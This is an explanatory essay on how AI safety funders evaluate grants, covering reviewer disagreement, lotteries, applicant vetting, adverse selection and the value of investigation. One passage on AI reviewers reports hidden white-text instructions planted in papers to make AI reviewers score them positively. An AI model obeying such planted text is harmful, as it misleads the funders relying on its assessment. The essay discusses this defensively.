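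According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant's annual sum was half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to spend usefully, and MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. This kept MIRI from depending on one funder. It gave less protection against misjudging the research, because Open Philanthropy's announcement may have influenced the other donors.

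In the same year the officer published his own estimate of how likely Agent Foundations research was to be very helpful. He first put the chance at about 20%, because he doubted that the research's formal descriptions would fit early advanced AI systems and because few AI researchers championed it. He then halved the figure, since he thought that training AI systems to reason in ways people approve of might solve the problem without it.

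However, he did not treat a lack of advocates as decisive. MIRI's work on *decision theory*, the study of how an agent should choose, also had few advocates among professional philosophers, but the handful who he knew had studied it seriously thought it was a significant advance. He still wanted some of the research to continue, because few others would fund it and further work would show whether he had misjudged it.

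### What happened to MIRI's research

The grant was for general support, so MIRI was free to change direction. According to its January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024), its main focus from 2017 to 2020 was a new set of engineering-heavy projects. It kept most of this work private. The enthusiastic review had covered a different programme, so Open Philanthropy could not use it to judge whether the new projects were any good.

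In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that its main project had "largely failed". He could not say whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. If the person in charge couldn't tell these apart afterwards, a grantmaker is very unlikely to be able to do so from a progress report. Open Philanthropy had meanwhile given MIRI further support, including a grant that a committee decided on in 2019, worth $2.65 million over two years.

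Agent Foundations continued on a smaller scale until June 2024, when the team left to work independently. MIRI (2024) praised the team's "stellar work", but said that AI had advanced so fast that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about getting significant results in time. By then, MIRI had turned to policy and public warnings. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) said that technical research had stopped being its main focus in about 2022.

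This partly vindicates the advisers of 2016, who had said the research would be least useful if AI progressed quickly through deep learning. It does not vindicate the research they preferred, since MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most other approaches. They moved to policy because they doubted that any technical work would succeed soon enough. These events also do not show that the mathematics was poor. One MIRI employee, speaking for himself, still considers the Agent Foundations team a clear success because its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency in AI.

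### How far grant reviewers agree

MIRI's papers were unusual, and a dozen reviewers is a small sample. Public science funders have much more data, and their reviewers also disagree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH applications* (Pier et al., 2018), 43 scientists assessed 25 cancer research applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in panels modelled on the agency's own. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for two different applications.

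All 25 applications were good enough to win NIH money eventually, nine of them only after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) objected to this in *When zero may not be zero*. Researchers often measure agreement as *reliability*:

reliability = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

Here *B* is how much applications differ in average score, and *W* is how much reviewers differ over the same application. If *B* is 4 and *W* is 2, reliability is 0.67. If only the best applications remain, and *B* falls to 0.2 while *W* stays at 2, reliability is 0.09. Erosheva and her colleagues found reliability above 0.6 when they used data on the full range of applications to NIH and another reviewing body.

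Both findings can be true if reviewers recognise weak proposals but cannot rank the good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found the same pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

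By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assessed applications to a large EU fellowship programme. The study suggests that strong applications and fierce competition may partly explain this. Scores were generally high, and reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will agree closely even if they can't identify the best ones.

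Choosing reviewers differently may not reduce disagreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors it tested, which included reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, had only small effects on disagreement.

Reviewers agree least when ranking good proposals. This is a serious problem for AI safety funders, because most of the gain comes from recognising the rare project that is ten times as valuable as other respectable applications. AI safety reviewers also disagree about what the problem is, so their scores may be even further apart, and grantmakers have reason to read the comments before averaging the scores. If one reviewer gives a proposal a 3 and another gives it a 9, one may have found an error the other missed, or they may expect different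 kinds of AI. A grantmaker can have the error checked, but to settle the other disagreement she has to forecast what kind of AI will be built.

### Whether higher scores lead to better research

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong, so researchers have also compared their scores with the results of the research. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The relationship held after controlling for applicants' earlier publications, earlier grants and institutions, so the scores reflected more than applicants' reputations.

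In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data for only the 102,740 grants ranked in the top 20%, because a typical applicant now must score about that well to be funded. Within that group, scores predicted later productivity poorly. *Registered report protocol*, the published plan for the Norwegian study, quotes a literature review that describes peer review as "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

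None of these studies can show how the rejected projects would have turned out if NIH had funded them. Data on funded grants will therefore understate reviewers' value if they are good at rejecting hopeless work, and will omit the loss if they reject brilliant but odd ideas.

Citations are a much worse measure of research quality in AI safety than in biomedicine, where they are at least a rough sign that other scientists found a paper useful. Researchers might cite a test of AI agents hundreds of times because it helps them build better agents, which critics feared the Princeton benchmark would do. An evaluation that persuades a company to delay a dangerous model may get no citations if the company keeps it confidential. Training reviewers to predict citations would therefore help a funder find popular research, but could make it worse at finding research that improves safety.

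AI safety funders could ask reviewers to estimate the probability of outcomes closer to what they want, such as another team reproducing a result or a developer changing its practice because of it. Within a few years, funders could see which reviewers had predicted well enough to consult again. But some of the research with the strongest case for being important, such as Agent Foundations in 2016, can't be expected to produce such outcomes that soon.

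### Drawing lots among good proposals

If reviewers can identify weak proposals but not rank the rest, a funder could use a *partial lottery*, in which reviewers reject the applications that fall below a standard and the funder picks among the others at random. Some schemes fund the clear favourites first and use the lottery only for applications near the cut-off.

Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu et al., 2020) surveyed the applicants. Of those who replied, 63% thought random selection was acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. Only 40% favoured it for other kinds of grant, and support was higher among people who had won. The British Academy began a trial of random selection for its small research grants in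 2022 and has reported a wider mix of successful applicants.

Such results show that researchers will tolerate a lottery and that it may weaken the advantage of well-known names, but not that it funds research as good as what reviewers would have chosen. To test that, a funder would have to assign some money by lottery and some by ranking within the same pool of applications, then compare the research years later.

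In AI safety, lotteries are best suited to small, similar grants, such as stipends for people entering the field. Awarding a few of these by lottery would save the grantmaker time, and polished writing would help applicants only to qualify for the draw.

Choosing by lottery among proposals that pass a threshold could lose a lot of value when projects are ambitious. Suppose 20 proposals pass and there is money for 10. One is worth 50 units and the others are worth one each. A lottery funds the best one half the time. A reviewer who selects it 70% of the time adds almost 10 units on average, about as much as all the other winners combined, even if she ranks the rest no better than chance. The threshold would also have to exclude projects that might do harm, and reviewers disagree about which those are.

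### AI models as reviewers

AI models appeal to funders as reviewers because they can read a proposal in seconds and cost almost nothing to query again, but confidentiality is an early obstacle. In 2023 the NIH barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications, because uploading an application could expose the applicant's unpublished ideas.

There is some evidence that language models can judge technical promise. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) compared how well human experts and models could pick which of two competing ideas from AI papers had done better on standard tests. On pairs about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A model trained for the task and able to look up related papers was right 64.4% of the time. Ordinary models did no better than chance, but they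 are now well over a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The experts' score may be the more important finding for grantmakers. The questions were about technical success in the experts' own field and had measured answers, but the experts still could not pick the winner from a description.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned research ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out. Some ideas came from people and some from a language model. When reviewers saw only the written ideas, they tended to rate the model's more highly. Once the projects were finished, the scores for the model's ideas fell much further, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. If applicants use models to write proposals, reviewers may therefore overrate their plans. One defence is to pay for a small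 pilot before committing the rest of the money.

Applicants can also tailor their proposals to AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers, some in white text, telling any AI reviewer to be positive. A funder can easily remove hidden text, but it is harder to deal with an applicant who scores twenty drafts with the same model the funder uses and submits the best one. It would help if the funder used several models, kept its reviewing instructions private, and had a person read a random sample of the rejected proposals.

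AI models look most useful for the kind of work Open Philanthropy gave its outside reviewers. A current model could probably have found both the gaps in MIRI's proof and the 2013 theorem on delays within minutes. It would have helped much less with the advisers' main doubt, which depended on how people would build AI over the following twenty years.

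## Checking applicants' claims and finding out why other funders declined

Human and AI reviewers mostly judge what applicants have written. The grantmaker still has to find out whether it is true, whether the applicants can run the project, and what other funders know about them. Habryka (2026) writes in *Lightcone Commons* that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. Hazell found most applicants honest, but a grantmaker's checks also have to work on applicants who are not.

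### Past work, references, budgets and management

The two researchers with the sabotage monitor have published a paper. The grantmaker can pay someone to rerun the code. If the paper has six authors, she can also ask each of the pair which experiments they ran, what went wrong and how they fixed it. These questions expose people who took little part in the work, but a fluent applicant who attended every project meeting can give good answers about experiments someone else ran, though the other authors would know who ran them.

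An applicant's genuine record can also mislead a grantmaker. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, imagines an applicant with several papers in a field's top journals, where everyone in the field knows those journals are easy to get into. Linch made grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers often had to assess work far from their own. A grantmaker in that position has to ask someone in the field how people there recognise good work.

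The references an applicant chooses are nearly always favourable. Suppose 20 people have worked closely with him and five would praise him. He names three of the five, and all three calls go well. If the grantmaker picked three of the 20 at random, the chance of hearing only praise would be under 1%. She can find others who have worked with him among co-authors, former staff and anyone who left a project early. Some funders recruit evaluators who already know such people. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the Lightspeed round had about five evaluators, selected partly because their networks included applicants and references.

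An applicant can still pass this check by charming people whose opinions might matter later. A former assistant may therefore tell the grantmaker more than a famous co-author would. The grantmaker should ask the applicant before calling his current employer, who may not know that he wants to leave.

According to its *Grantmaking Process*, Coefficient Giving asks applicants how they would use grants of different sizes. The pair, for example, might be asked whether they would drop one researcher, half the computing time or the harder experiments if they could have only $150,000. Their answer shows whether they know which part of the project matters most. But skilled grant-seekers expect the question and prepare several budgets in advance, and a sensible budget is no evidence that the research is worth doing.

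An organisation's management is harder to see from outside. The grantmaker can ask who has left in the past two years and why, whether the board has ever overruled the director, and who would run things if the director fell ill. Current staff may not answer candidly if their jobs depend on the grant, and neither may board members who are friends of the director. Former staff are freer to talk, although one who left after a quarrel may exaggerate.

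The legal checks come last and almost never stop a grant. Coefficient Giving says that over 99.5% of the grants it had conditionally approved received funding, and that in most of the other cases the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. A grantmaker with doubts about an applicant should not rely on the legal checks to find the problem.

### Small first grants

A small first grant lets a funder see how someone works before risking more money. How much the funder learns depends on what the applicant has to deliver. Suppose the grantmaker is 50% confident that an applicant is capable, and that 80% of capable applicants would deliver what a $30,000 grant paid for, against 30% of the others. If he delivers, her confidence rises to 73%. If he picked a task so easy that 70% of the others would also deliver, her confidence rises only to 53%. She should therefore choose the task herself, and make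 it the part of the project she most doubts.

For the sabotage monitor, a useful trial would test whether it catches attacks designed by somebody outside the team. The grantmaker would learn very little from a literature review, which would cost about the same. But some projects can't start small. A person leaving a secure job to found an organisation may need a year's salary before she has anything to show, and a funder that insists on a trial will lose her.

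### When the grantmaker knows the applicant

The person who knows most about an applicant is often a friend, housemate or former colleague, and so has a *conflict of interest*, a private reason to want a particular decision. The usual remedy is *recusal*, in which that person takes no part in the decision. In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers considered using it sparingly. Their draft policy, published in *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020), called for managers to recuse themselves if the applicant was a current partner or close relative. A manager who shared a house with an applicant could still vote, but the fund would disclose the connection if it made the grant. Managers would also have to disclose close friendships, which the draft defined as spending roughly four hours together a month.

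Several readers thought this too lax. Habryka answered that usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a given project, and that they were also the most likely to have a connection to it. In his experience, a recused manager stops arguing for the grant, nobody else has time to learn the subject, and the application usually fails. Jonas Vollmer objected that a recused manager could still pass on what he knew while the others investigated and voted. Wise (2023), in *COI policies for grantmakers*, suggests a similar arrangement. She also wants funders to tell the applicant that somebody else will decide on future applications, so that nobody starts or stays in a relationship for the sake of a grant.

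Vollmer's arrangement lets the grantmaker who knows the applicant share that knowledge but not vote, so it needs colleagues with time to investigate. The Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers had little time, so Habryka's objection was fair in their case, but it is weaker for a funder with full-time staff. Neither approach does much about an applicant who befriends six grantmakers and spends three hours a month with each, because the draft would not have required any of them to disclose the friendship.

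Coefficient Giving requires investigators to list any family, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. Under its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, its lawyers then recommend a remedy, which may be telling the approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or recusal. In choosing one, they consider whether another suitable reviewer is available. A subfield with two or three qualified grantmakers may have none, so the rules are likely to be loosest in small subfields where people all know each other.

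The organisation also generally discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards, though it took a different view in 2017. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, under which Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he could watch over its safety work. But as a board member he owed loyalty to OpenAI, and he also led the funder that would have to judge whether the grant had been wise. A commenter on Wise's post defended such seats as a way to keep some control over a large gift. Jeff Kaufman replied that this differs from a charity applying to a fund where one of its board members happens to work, a connection he thought should always be disclosed.

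### What other funders had already found

Even after her own checks, a grantmaker may know less about a project than a funder that rejected it last year. Linch warned new donors about the resulting *adverse selection*, in which the proposals still unfunded are worse than average for reasons the next funder cannot see. He wrote that if a donor hears of a reasonably well-known project that still has no money, there is a fairly high chance that other grantmakers have already considered and rejected it.

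He described cases he had seen, most of them at the Long-Term Future Fund. He changed some details and merged some cases to protect the people involved.

| Type of case | What the managers saw at first | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about an unfamiliar field | An academic proposed a new line of safety research | A scientist in an adjacent field said it was a common line of inquiry there |
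| Claims about an unfamiliar field | An applicant wanted to re-evaluate AI safety from a neglected academic perspective | Someone in the general field said the applicant's published work lacked rigour |
| Safety in name only | The application had buzzwords and several endorsements | They could not tell the work apart from research that makes AI more capable |
| Earlier grants | Former grantees sent promising new proposals | One had produced no results and no explanation, and another only mediocre results |
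| Competence | Another funder had rejected the applicant | That funder described serious professional failings, and the field was a sensitive one |
| Character | One manager had heard rumours | Linch investigated and found enough concerns about integrity to refuse |
| Minor warning signs | Another grantmaker had already paid, apparently without the same checks | None of Linch's worries came true |
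| Donors relying on the fund | Donors said they had paid because they were sure the fund would | The fund had already rejected some of the projects |

In the cases about unfamiliar fields, one phone call was enough to change the assessment of the application, and a donor who didn't know the right person to call would have had no reason to doubt it. In the last case, the donors treated the fund's judgment as a guarantee without asking what that judgment was.

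The list can't show how often funders decline a project for a serious reason they don't disclose. Linch chose the cases partly because they were interesting or involved a risk of harm, and he says that funders mostly reject projects because the expected results don't justify the cost. Readers also get only his side. That makes the case in which his worries weren't borne out valuable, because if the other grantmaker had waited for his approval, a sound project might have lost its funding.

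### Why refusals come without reasons

Linch thinks it would often be unwise or unethical for a fund to publish its reasons for declining an application. The managers may have learned something in confidence. Writing up a refusal takes time, and a public attack on an unsuccessful applicant looks like bullying. Some good applicants would stay away if they expected public criticism. Published verdicts could also start an *information cascade*, in which each funder follows the last without making its own assessment.

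Rejected applicants often don't hear the reasons either. Linch once wrote fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant, but colleagues talked him out of sending it. He thinks they were probably right, though he regrets that the fund gave so little feedback. So when a later funder asks applicants why they were turned down, they may not know.

A refusal can also have little to do with merit. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject proposals that were plausibly good enough, or leave them waiting, because it had too few grantmakers to assess them. Funders' own preferences blocked other proposals. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's head admits that over time he adapted what he would consider to the host charity's operational needs. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a discussion page started by Luke Muehlhauser, thought that a refusal from Open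 Philanthropy used to mean roughly that most of its staff preferred other grants, but that this no longer followed once its relationship with Good Ventures had changed.

### The winner's curse in numbers

When several funders assess the same project, the one most willing to pay for it is often the one who has overestimated it most, a problem known as the *winner's curse*. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman explains it in terms of counterfactual value. If other funders could have funded the project, the grantmaker's money makes a difference only if they all chose not to, and they may have known something the grantmaker doesn't.

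Suppose the true value of projects follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each funder sees the true value plus its own error, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. If a grantmaker sees +2, she should expect a true value of 1, because her errors vary as much as the projects do, so on average half of what she sees is error.

Now she learns that four other funders assessed the project independently and saw −0.5 on average. With *n* independent assessments, the best estimate is

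estimate = (sum of all the assessments) / (*n* + 1)

The extra 1 in the denominator counts the average project's value, 0, as one more assessment. The five assessments add up to 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, so she should lower her estimate to 0, that of an average project, even though she has found no mistake in her own work.

If three of the four funders had copied the fourth, whose assessment was −0.5, she would have only two independent assessments, and her estimate would be (2 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.5. If the funders shared advisers and friends but didn't copy each other outright, her estimate would fall between 0.5 and the figure for four independent opinions. If she needs an estimate of at least 0.4 to make the grant, her decision depends on whether the four opinions were independent.

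| What she learns about the other funders | Her estimate of the true value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| Four independent funders saw −0.5 on average | 0.00 |
| The same, but the four funders' errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.33 |
| One funder saw −0.5 and three copied it | 0.50 |
| One funder declined, score unknown | 0.67 |
| Four independent funders declined, scores unknown | 0.19 |

In the last two rows, each funder pays if it sees +1 or more. Learning only that four funders refused lowers her estimate almost as much as learning their four scores, provided that all four read the proposal and judged it on its merits. If they had no staff to read it, her estimate should stay at 1.

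AI safety funders may not judge applications independently. In 2023 the chair of the Long-Term Future Fund also worked at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds announced that the chair would step down, and hoped the separation would bring more diverse views and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Before then, refusals from both funders could easily have reflected one person's opinion. Similarly, if several funders support a project only because the first one did, their support amounts to a single endorsement.

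A grantmaker can therefore learn a lot by asking each funder whether it investigated, what it found and whom it spoke to before deciding. Michael Dickens, commenting on Linch's post, draws the general rule that a newcomer should defer more to other funders if most of them do their own research, and do more research of her own if they mostly follow each other.

### Manifund's case for ignoring many refusals

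Austin Chen of Manifund answered that guarding against adverse selection might not be worth much of his organisation's effort. He thought early AI safety funding was more like investing in very young companies than choosing a university class. An investor will happily lose money on 99 companies to find one that grows a thousandfold, whereas a university wants a high average and so has to avoid bad choices. He gave the example of his own forecasting company, Manifold, which he says looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for an early grant. A leading start-up programme had turned it down.

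Chen's argument doesn't depend on this one success, which proves little by itself. The bell curve in the last example leaves out the rare project that is worth more than all the others together, and wrongly refusing such a project loses a great deal of value. EA Funds wants its Transformative AI Fund to be "tolerant of failure" for much the same reason.

Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a grant can do harm. A funder might pay for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or support someone who handles dangerous information badly. Chen agreed that the risk was real and used two sets of made-up numbers to show when it matters.

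In his first set of 100 projects, one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing. Funding them all produces +600. Ignoring the money saved on the other 90, a funder who picked only ten and avoided every harmful project would need more than a 60% chance of including the +1,000 project to do better. In his second set, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding everything produces −1,000.

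A background check that stops three-quarters of harmful projects would prevent 300 units of harm on average in the first set, which makes it worthwhile if it has less than a 30% chance of also stopping the great project. In the second set it would prevent 2,250 units, more than both great projects are worth. Chen's intuition is that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, so he expects the world to look like his first set. Nobody has data that could confirm this for AI safety.

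A grantmaker can still sort proposals by the damage they could do. If two postdocs want to study the internals of a small language model, the worst outcome is probably a wasted year, so Chen's approach suits their proposal well. It is much less suited to a lobbying campaign or a study of how AI could help make pathogens. For projects like these, the grantmaker should ask other funders about the applicants even when the proposal looks excellent.

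The unilateralist's curse applies to funders too. If five funders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 41%. For the same reason, having several funders helps a brilliant project that nine in ten would fail to recognise. *Lightcone Commons* leaves both possibilities open, because no evaluator or funder on the platform can block another's grant, though they can criticise it to try to dissuade the others.

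### What funders may tell each other about applicants

Scott Alexander, a writer who also runs a grants programme, asked why grantmakers had no private channel for requesting information about applicants. Linch said he was working on one. Another manager replied that the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had exchanged information semi-systematically for about a year, but that data protection and the sensitivity of the material ruled this out for most applications. Chen thought checks with other funders were worth the delay for grants above about $50,000. Manifund had consulted others on two of its roughly 20 grants.

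A commenter called Yellow objected to the whole idea. She argued that if a judgment is too uncertain or too unkind to publish, it is also unfair for funders to share it privately, because the applicant can't respond. She didn't want an acquaintance's low opinion of someone's work to reach every funder in the field. She wanted funders to expose proven plagiarism or faked data publicly, and to drop most weaker complaints or leave other funders to judge for themselves.

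Linch decided what to tell another funder mainly by asking whether it could find the information for itself. If the funder knew nobody in a field, he would pass on an expert's view that supposedly new research there was routine. He would also share his assessment of an earlier project whose results were private. He would share concerns about character too, but would give only his own conclusion if his source had not agreed to more. He would not mention that a proposal had fallen below his fund's bar or that published work was poor, because the other funder could read the proposal or the work for itself. He also would not repeat anything told in confidence, such as a family tragedy that had kept someone from finishing a project.

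His rule protects applicants from some gossip, but a bare conclusion about character is the hardest kind of information to check. If four funders heard the same story from one former colleague, a fifth may mistake it for four independent warnings. This is the copying error from the winner's curse example, and here it can end a career as well as distort an estimate. A funder passing on a concern should say whether it saw the evidence itself, where the story came from and whether the applicant has had a chance to respond. If putting the allegation to the applicant would expose a junior colleague who spoke in confidence, the funder can look for a document or a second witness before telling anyone else.

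Funders can settle some of this beforehand by asking applicants where else they have applied and whether those funders may talk to each other. The Long-Term Future Fund shared applications with Lightcone Commons only where it had permission. Under its privacy policy, Coefficient Giving may occasionally share personal information with funding partners. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators decide who can read their assessments, and in later rounds they will be able to read some earlier comments about returning applicants. This will save them from repeating work, but they will also keep seeing a mistaken comment until someone corrects it.

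*We’re building grantmaking.ai* proposes public evaluation instead, on a site where applicants keep one profile for all funders. Applicants could then correct errors, and everyone could see who had relied on whose judgement. But few people will publicly accuse a colleague of faking data, so funders would still need a private way to hear the most serious complaints.

### Accepting some deception without rewarding it

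No funder can catch every dishonest applicant without turning away some honest people who are new, awkward or badly connected. Stein-Perlman advises grantmakers to be "somewhat muggable", because those who never risk being fooled will miss some great opportunities. But he would much rather lose money to bad luck than to someone who set out to exploit him. A successful trick is likely to attract more people who try it, whereas one unlucky grant doesn't make another more likely.

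He gives the example of urgency. If a grantmaker pays quickly whenever applicants say they need the money by Friday, other applicants will learn to wait until Thursday to tell her about their projects. She can ask what set the deadline. A conference date or a competing job offer is easy to confirm. If the applicant just applied late, she can leave the proposal in the ordinary queue, even if that sometimes means losing a good project. She can also pay in instalments, so that someone who deceives her gets a few months' money instead of a year's.

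In a comment under *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman says he funds a small project if it is within his remit, seems great, and is very unlikely to turn out worse than burning the money. A $10,000 experiment by an unknown student usually passes this test. A plan to "empower this sketchy person and hope they do good things", which he tells grantmakers to fear, fails it whatever the amount, because the person may use the money and the funder's reputation to do harm.

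## Deciding how much investigation a grant deserves

A grantmaker has to decide how deeply to investigate a grant before she knows what she would find, and investigating takes staff time and keeps applicants waiting. If she reran a student's code, called six of the student's former colleagues and consulted four other funders about a $10,000 experiment, her time would cost more than the experiment. The same checks would cost little compared with a $10 million grant.

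### What a check is worth

Suppose a project asks for $1 million and has a 20% chance of being worth five times the bar, but is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is the same as that of $1 million spent at the bar, so funding it without investigation gains nothing over a grant at the bar.

Suppose the grantmaker can run a check that passes 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. Of 100 such proposals, 16 good ones and 16 bad ones pass. Each good one gains $4 million over the bar and each bad one loses $1 million, so the average gain across all 100 is $0.48 million per proposal. A perfect check would gain $0.8 million per proposal.

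A grantmaker should compare the gain from a check with the value she could add by spending the same hours on other work. Suppose 50 grantmakers direct $1 billion a year and each works 2,000 hours, so they direct $10,000 per hour of work. If their grants are worth 1.5 times the bar on average, each hour adds $5,000 of value above the bar. A 60-hour check therefore uses $0.3 million of her time. Subtracting that from the check's $0.48 million gain leaves a net gain of $0.18 million.

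A shorter check may be better. Suppose ten hours, enough for a long interview and a few calls, would pass 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. That check would gain $0.32 million and cost $0.05 million, for a net gain of $0.27 million. Each of the other 50 hours would add only $3,200 and cost $5,000, so she should stop after ten.

The value of a check also depends on how promising the project looked beforehand. The table shows this for the 60-hour check, without subtracting anything for her time.

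| Chance that the project is good | Gain from the best decision without a check | Gain with the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 (decline) | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $0 (decline) | $0.14M | $0.14M |
| 20% | $0 | $0.48M | $0.48M |
| 30% | $0.50M (fund) | $0.82M | $0.32M |
| 50% | $1.50M (fund) | $1.50M | $0 |

She gains nothing from the check at 5%, because a project that passes is still below the bar, or at 50%, because one that fails is still at the bar. Only the checks at 20% and 30% are worth 60 hours of her time, and the one at 30% is barely worth it.

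At $5,000 an hour, the 100 hours that Open Philanthropy's programme officer spent studying MIRI's agenda in 2016 would be worth $500,000, as much as the grant that followed. But an hour was probably worth less then, because there was less money to direct, and what he learned could also inform later grants.

Investigation also delays grants. If a tenth of the good projects fall apart while applicants wait, the 60-hour check is worth $64,000 less.

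### How many grantmakers there are

Hazell made his estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in about 20 minutes in March 2026 and has low confidence in it. It counts people who investigate and recommend grants, in full-time equivalents. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles would bring the number to perhaps 70 to 90. He expected AI safety grantmakers to handle more than $1 billion in 2026, up from hundreds of millions in 2025.

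Investigating grants is only part of a grantmaker's job. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient Giving on other work, such as advising grantees, hiring and writing strategy memos.

A funder that has no time to investigate a proposal still has to decide what to do with it, and leaving it in the queue is one such decision. Hazell reports that his former employer refused or delayed plausible proposals because it lacked staff. This is good evidence of a staff shortage, but not of how much value the field lost, because nobody investigated those proposals properly. Hazell was also writing to recruit grantmakers.

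Coefficient Giving paused its AI governance call for proposals, partly to free staff for active grantmaking. That may well be a good use of their time, since by Stein-Perlman's arithmetic one exceptional find is worth many sound decisions on grants near the funding bar. But the pause also closed a route to funding for people the staff had never met.

### The money expected from AI companies

Grantmakers may soon have much more money to direct. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* puts the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion and reports that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. This pledge was worth about $9.5 billion at the next day's closing price for every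 1% of the company that they own. The pledge is to charity in general, with no set share for AI safety.

Many employees also plan to give. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that about half take part in the company's donation matching, and that early hires could have their donations matched three to one.

Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists possible uses for the fund, including large donations to nonprofits and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It does not list outside safety research, and Anthropic does its own AI safety research, so independent safety groups shouldn't count on this money.

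Anthropic employees can't sell all their shares at once. On the first day of trading, directors, officers and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $28 billion at the next day's close. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists further releases of 303 million shares on each of 15 December and 5 January, and 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company reports its annual results. Those later totals don't show how much belongs to staff, and nobody has to sell or donate. But large donations could arrive within months, and a funder that waits for them before hiring grantmakers will probably have too few.

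Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger used her estimate to project that donors will give roughly $40 billion a year if they spend 10% of those assets annually. This money would go to all causes and add to existing American philanthropy, which came to $617.2 billion in 2025 according to Fortune (2026).

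The 10% is an assumption. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that the new donors will behave much like earlier ones and pay out at rates closer to the minimum than the maximum. US law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year. At that rate, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $18.5 billion a year.

Nobody knows what share will go to AI safety. One percent of $40 billion would give the field $400 million a year, and 5% would give it $2 billion, about twice what Hazell expected all its grantmakers to direct in 2026. Campaigners for other causes want the money too. Fortune describes some of them organising dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI, to interest staff in farm animal welfare. Berger's organisation, Coefficient Giving, is on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes this year, but he says he has "basically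 no idea" how large it will become, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

More money would make detailed checks less worthwhile, because a wasted dollar matters less when money is plentiful, while the grantmaker's hours are as scarce as before. Suppose new donations halve the bar. The good project in the example is then worth ten times the bar, and funding the proposal without investigating gains $1 million. The 60-hour check raises the gain to $1.28 million, so it adds $0.28 million, compared with $0.48 million at the old bar.

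The field may also have too few projects to fund. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes Ransohoff's view that the money could support 100 organisations like GiveWell and will arrive faster than anyone can now absorb it. If good projects are scarce, grantmakers should spend the hours they save finding founders rather than approving weaker proposals faster.

### Ways to stretch a grantmaker's time

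The most direct remedy is to hire more grantmakers. A new grantmaker who matched the average of $5,000 an hour would add $10 million a year over the bar. She will probably add less at first, while experienced colleagues spend time training her, and she might otherwise have been a good researcher. Still, Coefficient Giving's technical team believes its grants stayed as good when it tripled its staff. Hazell found hiring rounds very competitive but wanted more applicants who knew the field well.

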